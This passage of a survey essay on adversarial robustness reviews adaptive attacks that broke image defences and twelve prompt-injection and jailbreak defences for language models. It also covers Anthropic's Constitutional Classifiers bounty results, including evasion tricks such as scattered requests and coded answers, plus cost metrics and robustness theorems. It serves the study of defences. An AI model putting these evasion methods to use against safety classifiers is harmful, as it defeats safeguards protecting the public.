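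The new attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often tested their defences with attacks that had broken earlier ones, without adapting the attacks to the new defence. Many had also chosen a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success. For example, an attacker who has to fool both a classifier and a detector might maximise the sum of two scores, one for each. That sum can be very high when the input fools the classifier overwhelmingly but the detector still catches it. Even a perfect search for the highest sum could therefore miss an adversarial example that fools both.

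Some designers combined their defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding.

No single attack broke all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so surviving a standard suite of attacks such as AutoAttack is not enough to show that a defence works. They sent their results to the teams that designed the defences, and all but one, which did not reply, agreed that the attacks worked.

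### Twelve defences for language models

Designers of defences for language models mostly went back to weaker tests. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, many tried their defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or prompt injections. One reason is that gradient attacks are much less effective on text. An attacker cannot change a word slightly, as he can a pixel's brightness, and changing one word can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known gradient method takes about 256,000 queries to find a suffix of only 20 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

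The researchers therefore used four families of attack on twelve recent defences:

- Gradient attacks estimate which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that work better.
- Search keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model produce variations on them.
- Human attackers work by trial and error. More than 500 people entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

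For each defence, the researchers picked the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They checked its successes by hand because the automated attackers sometimes learned to get high scores without achieving the intended result.

| Kind of defence | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
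| Training the model on known attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| A separate detector | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, also uses a hidden check. The attackers bypassed it in every case and got the model to do their task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

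The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show how much that rate depends on the attack. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language model does office tasks, such as managing messages and calendars, while reading data that contains hostile instructions. They measured success rates as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks, but above 95% with a search adapted to each defence. Human attackers produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

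The same researchers measured both rates on the same benchmark, so the rise comes from the attack, not from a difference in scoring. The low rate is therefore evidence only about old attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had similarly reported a rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, while the re-test found 96%.

On a subset of the tasks, the human attackers together broke every case, while the automated search broke 69%. This is a little unfair because it compares one algorithm with the combined efforts of hundreds of people. But it does mean that a defence can survive a good automated attack and still be easy for people to break.

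The tests of MELON also give a rare measurement of how much it helps to keep a defence secret. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time.

### How far the re-tests generalise

A successful attack within the rules is conclusive evidence against a defence, but a failed one, like any passed test, is only weak evidence for it. When Athalye and colleagues failed to lower the figure for adversarial training, they showed only that their own methods could not do it. The claim has become more credible because many people have since attacked such networks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a study of attacks on models that handle both images and text, still describes adversarial training as empirically robust. It adds that the method scales poorly to large models, protects only against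 the kind of change used in training, and somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

A defence can still be useful after its claims are refuted. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under the new attack, while an undefended network would have kept almost none. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some of the techniques they had defeated might still help if properly implemented and tested.

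The failure rate in these studies is also hard to generalise to other defences. Thirteen failures out of thirteen would let us be 95% confident that at least 79% of a wider group of defences would fail, but only if the thirteen were a random sample of that group. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, and when they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They did report every defence they picked, whatever the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* also picked defences to cover a range of techniques. The 2017 and 2018 batches are better samples, since the first consists of the earliest papers on detection and the second of every eligible paper from one conference. But both cover only academic proposals from a short period, and the 2018 batch excluded defences with proofs.

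Researchers who re-test defences also have advantages that many real attackers lack. In the 2025 study they had plenty of computing power, and the search attack on the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. Entrants in the competition could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it responded. These conditions are sensible for testing whether a defence is sound, but they make a monitored product look easier to attack than it is. The study's researchers thought detectors were useful against unsophisticated attackers.

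### Classifiers that slow attackers down

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has tested a defence called Constitutional Classifiers that is meant to make attacks take a lot of effort. It uses additional language models to check what the user sends and what Claude writes, and to block anything that looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains these classifiers. Its engineers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and have a language model generate examples of both. They then rewrite the examples in other languages, styles and known jailbreak formats, and train the classifiers on the result.

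Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks rather than every jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field, which in their main test was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In that test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. They submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Refusing that much makes attacks easier to block, but it made the prototype useless as a product.

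A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, while Claude without the classifiers blocked 14%. That test has the same weakness as the fixed lists used by other designers, although Sharma and colleagues included new kinds of jailbreak and some designed to get around classifiers.

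In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers. Its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which would have made their search easier than a real attacker's. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, while in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

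### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks and a redesigned system. Some attackers had scattered a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others had got the model to answer in coded language that a classifier could not interpret from the answer alone. The new classifier therefore evaluates the answer together with the request.

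Running the full classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so the final version starts with a simpler check, a weighted sum of many of the internal values Claude computes while writing an answer. This check adds almost no computation, and only the most suspicious 5.5% or so of exchanges go on to the full classifier.

The company again paid outsiders to attack each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

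| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost of the safeguard | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own copy of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%.

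The evidence on robustness is even weaker. At the previous generation's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, we would expect 3.7 in the final version's 198,000 attempts, and attackers found one. If the final version were no better, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, assuming the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true. The result is also what we would expect if the final version were exactly as robust as the version with two classifiers. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and needed 30 hours to find the one vulnerability, so it is clearly hard to break, but these numbers do not show that it is harder to break than earlier versions.

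The two-classifier version shows how little a failed attack proves. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, but expert attackers outside the programme then found several, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version either. Anthropic designed and scored the tests of both systems, although outsiders carried out the attacks.

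The developer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the original contest set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, since a method that got answers to only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise needs reliable help with many steps in a row. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a process has ten steps, and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting the detail he needs for each, his chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But an attacker can retry a failed step with a different method. He may also already know how to do some of the steps, so the argument works for a complete novice but is much weaker for someone with partial expertise.

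The attacks also made the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues disguised the questions and answers with two of the jailbreak methods. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way therefore gets help from a considerably worse model. But the difference between the two methods suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

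### Measuring robustness by the attacker's cost

Attack success rates do not distinguish a model that fails on the first attempt from one that fails on the tenth. Cryptographers avoid this problem by estimating the work needed to break a cipher. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack needs.

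Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the share of harmful requests that the attack gets answered within $\lambda$ attempts, and let $\bar C(\lambda)$ be the average number of operations spent on each request by then. Their main measure is the cost at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests:

$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda) : \hat R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\big\}.$$

They tested small models that anyone can download, with up to ten attempts per request. The table gives some of their results in trillions of operations:

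| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another language model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient attack cost 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Most of this increase comes from running a larger model, since the largest has 14 times as many parameters and the gradient attack runs it more than a hundred times per attempt. An attacker who wants to save money would use the templates anyway, and their cost less than tripled. A defender should therefore consider the cost of the cheapest attack that works, not the average cost across attacks.

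By this standard, the extra safety training did little. It increased the resources needed for the least demanding attack by about 16% and made the gradient attack easier. In another family of models, Tulu 3, the first stage of safety-relevant training gave the most protection, and later stages removed some of it. Templates succeeded within ten attempts on 50% of requests after the first stage and 90% after the last. A developer who tests a model midway through training could therefore misjudge how well the finished model resists attacks.

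These attacks take little computing time. The template attack took at most an hour for 200 requests on a single graphics processor, or 18 seconds per request. The gradient attack took at most three minutes per request. Making them ten times slower would not deter anyone, which is why Athalye and colleagues thought it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. They argued that a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

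But their argument depends on attacks taking very little effort at first. Raising the skilled work required from 18 seconds to 30 hours would stop many casual attackers, and raising it to several thousand hours might stop most criminals. *The Attacker Moves Second* makes a related distinction between a cipher that nobody can break with existing technology and a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. The second can still be worth having if a successful attack is worth less than the price of a day on the cluster.

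Counting operations also leaves out the hours people spend thinking of new attacks, the risk of losing an account, and the value of the answers, all of which matter for a hosted product. Anyone who relies on the count is assuming that each attacker starts from scratch. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend 30 hours on it, but if he publishes it, everyone else can use it without repeating the work until the developer blocks it.

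## Robustness scores over time, compared with capability scores

Re-testing a defence shows whether it works as well as its designers claimed, but measuring progress over several years requires a common test, in which every network faces the same attacks under the same limits. The largest such record is for CIFAR-10, where the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The leading networks in that record all rely on adversarial training.

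### Ten steps of attack for each step of training

In 2017 Madry and colleagues used adversarial training to tackle the defender's minimisation problem: choosing parameters $W$ that keep the loss low after the attacker has made the worst permitted change $r$ to every image. In practice, engineers attack a batch of training images using the current network, take an ordinary training step on the attacked images, and repeat with the next batch and the updated network.

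Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random change within the budget and repeats the step

$$r \leftarrow \text{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(r + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_r\,\ell(f(x+r,\,W),\,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\text{proj}_{\varepsilon}$ moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the fast gradient sign method in small steps, with a new gradient each time.

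Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 8, $\alpha$ is 2, and the random start raised one pixel value by 5. If raising the value more would increase the loss, the first step takes the change to 7. The second would take it to 9, so the projection sets it to 8. If the gradient then changes sign, the third step takes it back to 6. Each step updates all 3,072 values at once. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, and the range from −8 to 8 is 16 wide, so the change to any value can reach either end.

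In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculated how much compute adversarial training takes with a ten-step attack. Their unit is one run of the network on one image. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, 1 to compute the loss and 2 to compute the gradients. Each attack step takes 2 because it needs only the gradient for the image, so ten steps take 20. One more run on the unaltered image brings this to 21. The training step takes another 6, because the usual loss compares the network's outputs on the unaltered and attacked images. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary step. A one-step attack would reduce the total to 9 units, but one-step training tends to mask gradients.

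### A common test

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, published in 2020, leaves designers little room to choose a weak attack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, and the network gets credit for an image only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest point where the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so a masked gradient does not hinder it.

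RobustBench publishes AutoAttack results for networks from many research groups. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying an image. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), this is because adaptive attacks often break such defences and testing them properly takes more work. To discourage designers from tailoring defences to AutoAttack, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network, which it lists as the "best known" figure.

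### CIFAR-10 since 2017

The table gives the best network from selected years, by best known robust accuracy:

| Year | Main addition | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training with many-step attacks | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
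| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The old networks are also tested against modern attacks, so changes in testing don't explain the rise. The 2017 network is the one that still scored 47% after Athalye and colleagues attacked it. The share of images on which attacks succeed fell from 56% to 26% in seven years, dropping about 22 points by 2020 but only 8 in the next four years.

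The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still first in April 2026. But the list then had no networks published after 2024, so the standstill could be partly because researchers had stopped submitting new ones.

One entry seemed to have passed the record. It used MeanSparse, an operator added to a finished network to remove small variations in its internal values. The 2024 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack with MeanSparse and 73.71% without it. Someone then ran AutoAttack's two gradient-descent attacks with a smooth approximation in place of the operator's gradient, the method Athalye and colleagues had used to defeat thermometer encoding. The score with MeanSparse fell to 73.10%, slightly below the score without it. The same attack lowered another CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% it scores without the operator.

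A 2021 defence that added a different kind of layer to an existing network received a larger correction. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 71.28%, which would have beaten every other network of that year by more than four points. Adversarial examples made on the original network and transferred to the new one lowered this to 64.20%. Differences of a point or two near the top of the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

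*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports the highest newer figure, 74.97%. They changed the network's design and trained it for five times as long as the 2023 record holder. They presented the result as a gain of 3.9 points, but it is 1.3 points above the 2024 network. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the April 2026 list does not include their network. Huang and colleagues took a smaller version of that design and also trained it to match the internal values of an image generator, which raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%.

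### Harder images and the cost in clean accuracy

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The best network on RobustBench in April 2026 was from 2023, with a robust accuracy of 42.66%. MeanSparse had briefly appeared to raise this to 44.78%, but the same further attack cut it to 42.25%. Wu and colleagues reported 44.07%, again from their own tests.

On ImageNet, researchers usually halve the attacker's budget to 4 steps, so the scores aren't comparable with the CIFAR figures. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% robust accuracy at this budget for one of the strongest networks, and 79.7% clean accuracy. The robust figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, so it could easily be off by three points.

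Robust networks do worse on ordinary images, and papers on defences rarely report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network gets 99.5%. On ImageNet they averaged 77.94%, against 91%. The best ordinary networks use better designs, which explains part of this gap. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same or nearly the same design, the average loss was 8.5 points instead of 17.9. Theorists have asked whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

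A company that rarely faces attacks has good reason not to use the more robust network, because it scores 8.5 points lower on everyday inputs. Progress on the leaderboard therefore doesn't necessarily make products more robust.

### How much more computation would help

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved only because nobody had used a large enough network and enough data. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, which differed in how closely their output resembled real photographs. The researchers then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

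$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The formula worked well within the range of the experiments. It predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that the researchers had not used to fit it. According to the formula, the previous record holder was also too large for the computation used to train it. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same computation on more images, scored 71.59%, about a percentage point higher.

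Extrapolated further, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$, so this is an extrapolation by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that engineers keep using the same family of networks and the same training method. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up this method is impractical, but little evidence about what a better method could do.

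Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler formula. They trained 320 networks, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the use of synthetic data, and picked the best result at each level of computation. Robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by about 1.023, raising it from 70% to 71.6%, for example.

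Taking the 2024 record to 90% at that rate would require about 500 million times as much computation, close to the estimate of Bartoldson and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, because an exponent that rounds to 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and the answer ranges from about 600,000 times to more than $10^{17}$ times. The formula also has no upper limit, so it would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. Still, both studies find that each further point of robustness takes far more computation than the last.

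Larger language models are not consistently more robust either, according to research cited in the 2025 paper *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) still described robustness as unsolved "even on toy datasets like CIFAR-10". Solving it may not require a score of 100%, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that people wouldn't reach that either.

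They ran AutoAttack on their best network, which then misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those images, then the originals. On average they got about 64% of the attacked versions right. If they would also have got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the level where the formula predicts networks will stop improving.

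The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer showed their original class clearly enough. An image counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images) labelled it correctly. Some of the invalid images had become a blur. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

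| Test set | Network | People (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 attacked images | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The network is therefore about 17 points behind people, though it is 26 points short of a perfect score. The 17 points are a real failure, since people can still see what the images show. The other 9 or so are mostly a fault in the test, because a network that scored 100% would have to keep answering "horse" after the attacker had turned the horse into something else. This illustrates Goodfellow and Papernot's complaint that the neighbourhoods around labelled images are somewhat arbitrary. For some images, a proof that the label never changes within 8 steps would prove that the network behaves wrongly.

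The human figure is rough. Three researchers from the same team are a small and unusual sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network, so the result doesn't show how people would do against an attack designed for them. The attack also didn't cause all their mistakes. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Perhaps three or four of the ten missing points come from photographs that are hard to recognise anyway.

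Even a network that matches the human score might not classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two robust ImageNet networks gave different answers with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network's answers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3%). This result follows largely from the design, because whenever one network's answer matches a person's choice, the other's cannot. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not involved in making the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

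### Set beside a mathematics benchmark

Capability scores have sometimes risen much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 extremely difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That is a gain of more than 90 points in 14 months, compared with 30 points in seven years for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

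A percentage score depends on how hard the test items are and how widely their difficulty varies. If all the problems in a set are about equally hard, a modest improvement can take a system from solving almost none to solving almost all. The scores therefore don't show that mathematical ability improves at least about twenty times as fast as robustness.

The choice of perturbation budget has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues give results at two budgets for a basic adversarially trained network and for their best one:

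| Budget | Basic network | Best network | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 78.58% | 91.74% | 61% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 55.27% | 72.03% | 37% |

The same improvements in training make the problem look nearly solved at one budget and stubborn at the other. Larger budgets are harder still. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained adversarially scored 47% at a budget of 8 steps, 22% at 16 and 11% at 32. If researchers had settled on 2 steps or 32 in 2017, the history of the field would look quite different, even with the same achievements.

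Epoch corrected the faults in its problem set, while the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still counts the invalid images against every network.

Robustness also received less effort than capability. Bartoldson and colleagues use a rule of thumb to estimate that training a small version of Llama, Meta's language model, with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text took about $4\times10^{22}$ operations. That is up to 40 times as many as their record-setting robust network took. Companies earn money from systems that solve hard problems, but they don't sell classifiers of tiny photographs. Some of the difference in pace may therefore reflect how much people spent rather than how hard robustness is.

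Comparing clean and robust accuracy on the same images avoids some of these problems. According to Bunzel, the best ordinary network already got 99.37% of CIFAR-10 right in 2019, and the record has risen only to 99.5%. The best robust accuracy rose by 14 points from 2019 to 2024. Robust accuracy improved faster because clean accuracy had almost no room left to rise, but it was still about 26 points lower, or perhaps 17 after allowing for what people can recognise.

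AI systems went from failing nearly all of a very hard set of mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them, while classifiers of ten kinds of small photographs still failed against 3% changes in pixel brightness. These series support a claim about which came first, but they don't measure how much faster capability improved than robustness, and they can't show whether robustness would have kept up with equal funding.

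Even a robust accuracy of 100% would mean only that every attack tried so far had failed. One older network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its designers proved a lower limit of 32.24%, so a stronger attack could reduce the figure by at most 0.4 points. RobustBench gives no such limit for its top-ranked network.

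## Theorems on the limits of robust learning

A theorem can cover every possible classifier, whereas a leaderboard covers only the networks people have submitted and so can't show whether robust classifiers are impossible or only hard to build. But a theorem applies only to tasks that meet its assumptions. Theorists mostly study artificial data, such as points on a sphere, to keep the mathematics manageable, and it is often unclear how closely these data resemble photographs or text.

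### Accuracy against robustness

Robust networks usually do worse on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, asked whether this is a fault of the training methods, and described a simple task where no method can avoid it. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $q$ and $-y$ otherwise.
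- Each of $d$ weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and variance 1, independently of the others.

Suppose $q$ is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with $\mu = 0.03$. A single weak feature matches the label's sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03, and the sign is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

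| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a change of 0.06 in every weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Use only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Best rule for clean data, using both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

No cleverer rule escapes this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, and the attacker can change each feature by $2\mu$ or more, then

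$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta.$$

With $q = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

The attack makes the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of the −1 class. If the example's strong feature is right, it then can't be told apart from an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to treat the two alike, so it can't be right about both. Unaltered examples with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with a clean error of $\delta$ gets at most a share $\delta/0.05$ of them wrong. It gets at most the same share of their attacked look-alikes right. These look-alikes make up 95% of all attacked examples, so accuracy under attack is at most $0.95\,\delta/0.05 = 19\delta$. The other 5% of attacked examples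 can't raise this limit.

The theorem assumes that no robust feature is perfectly reliable. If $q$ were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy with or without an attack. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can make large changes. A change of 0.06 in each of 10,000 features has a Euclidean length of 6, which equals the distance between the averages of the two classes' weak features. The attack therefore moves a typical example into the middle of the other class. Someone who knew how the data arise, but not that there was an attacker, would put the odds in favor of the wrong label at more than three million to one. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises a related objection. It works through a two-feature version of the task and concludes that, under its definition, the altered inputs are not proper adversarial examples.

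*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for image classification, because test sets do not seem to contain very similar images from different classes. If all images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, a classifier that gives each image's label to everything within one budget of it is accurate and robust on all of them. But constructing this classifier requires the labels of the test images, so the argument shows that a good classifier exists without showing how to learn it.

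The experiments by Tsipras and colleagues fit a trade-off that depends on the task and the budget. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.6% with a budget of 2 steps out of 255, and to 79.6% with a budget of 8. On MNIST, clean accuracy was practically the same with ordinary training (99.31%) as with adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 (99.36%).

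### More examples

The limit in the Tsipras task holds even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies an obstacle that enough data would remove.

In the main model, points in the +1 class have centre $\theta$, a list of $d$ numbers of size about 1, and points in the −1 class have centre $-\theta$. Each point equals its class's centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from labelled examples.

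Suppose there are 10,000 values, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. A learner who has seen one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as weights. About 42% of these weights have the wrong sign, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds everything up, and it gets over 99.9% of new examples right. An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 can exploit all the bad weights at once, which lowers accuracy to about 47%. If the learner instead averages the results from ten examples, the weights are good enough to keep accuracy above 99.9% under the same attack.

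Schmidt and colleagues proved that the need for extra examples grows with the size of the input. They let the noise grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, slowly enough that one example still gives 99% clean accuracy. For a constant budget $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.25, a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough for 99% robust accuracy. With noise at this level and a centre drawn at random, they also showed that for some constant $c$,

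$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{expected robust error} \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right).$$

With that few examples, no learning method can do noticeably better than always giving the same answer. The theorem does not specify a useful value of $c$, so it shows how the number of examples required grows, but not how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

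In the proof, the attacker has seen the same examples as the learner. The best estimate of where new +1 examples will be centred is some list $z$, and for −1 examples it is $-z$. The attacker subtracts $z$ from every new +1 example and adds it to every new −1 example. Judging from the training data, both classes are now centred on zero, so the learner can only guess. The attack stays within the budget if every entry of $z$ is smaller in magnitude than $\varepsilon$, which is likely when there are few examples, because they give little evidence about each entry. The same change works on a whole class and against every learning method, much as real adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

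The same paper shows that the need for extra examples depends on the data. In a second model, every value is either +1 or −1, and one example is again enough for good accuracy on unaltered inputs. Rounding each value of an attacked input to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs no extra examples to be robust. A classifier that only computes a weighted sum still needs many more. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed for robustness on them. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

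Experiments on photographs also give some direct evidence that too little data is a problem. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 47% of attacked test images correctly, but its accuracy on attacked training images was about 50 points higher. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on the training images, but that robustness did not carry over to new ones. On a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

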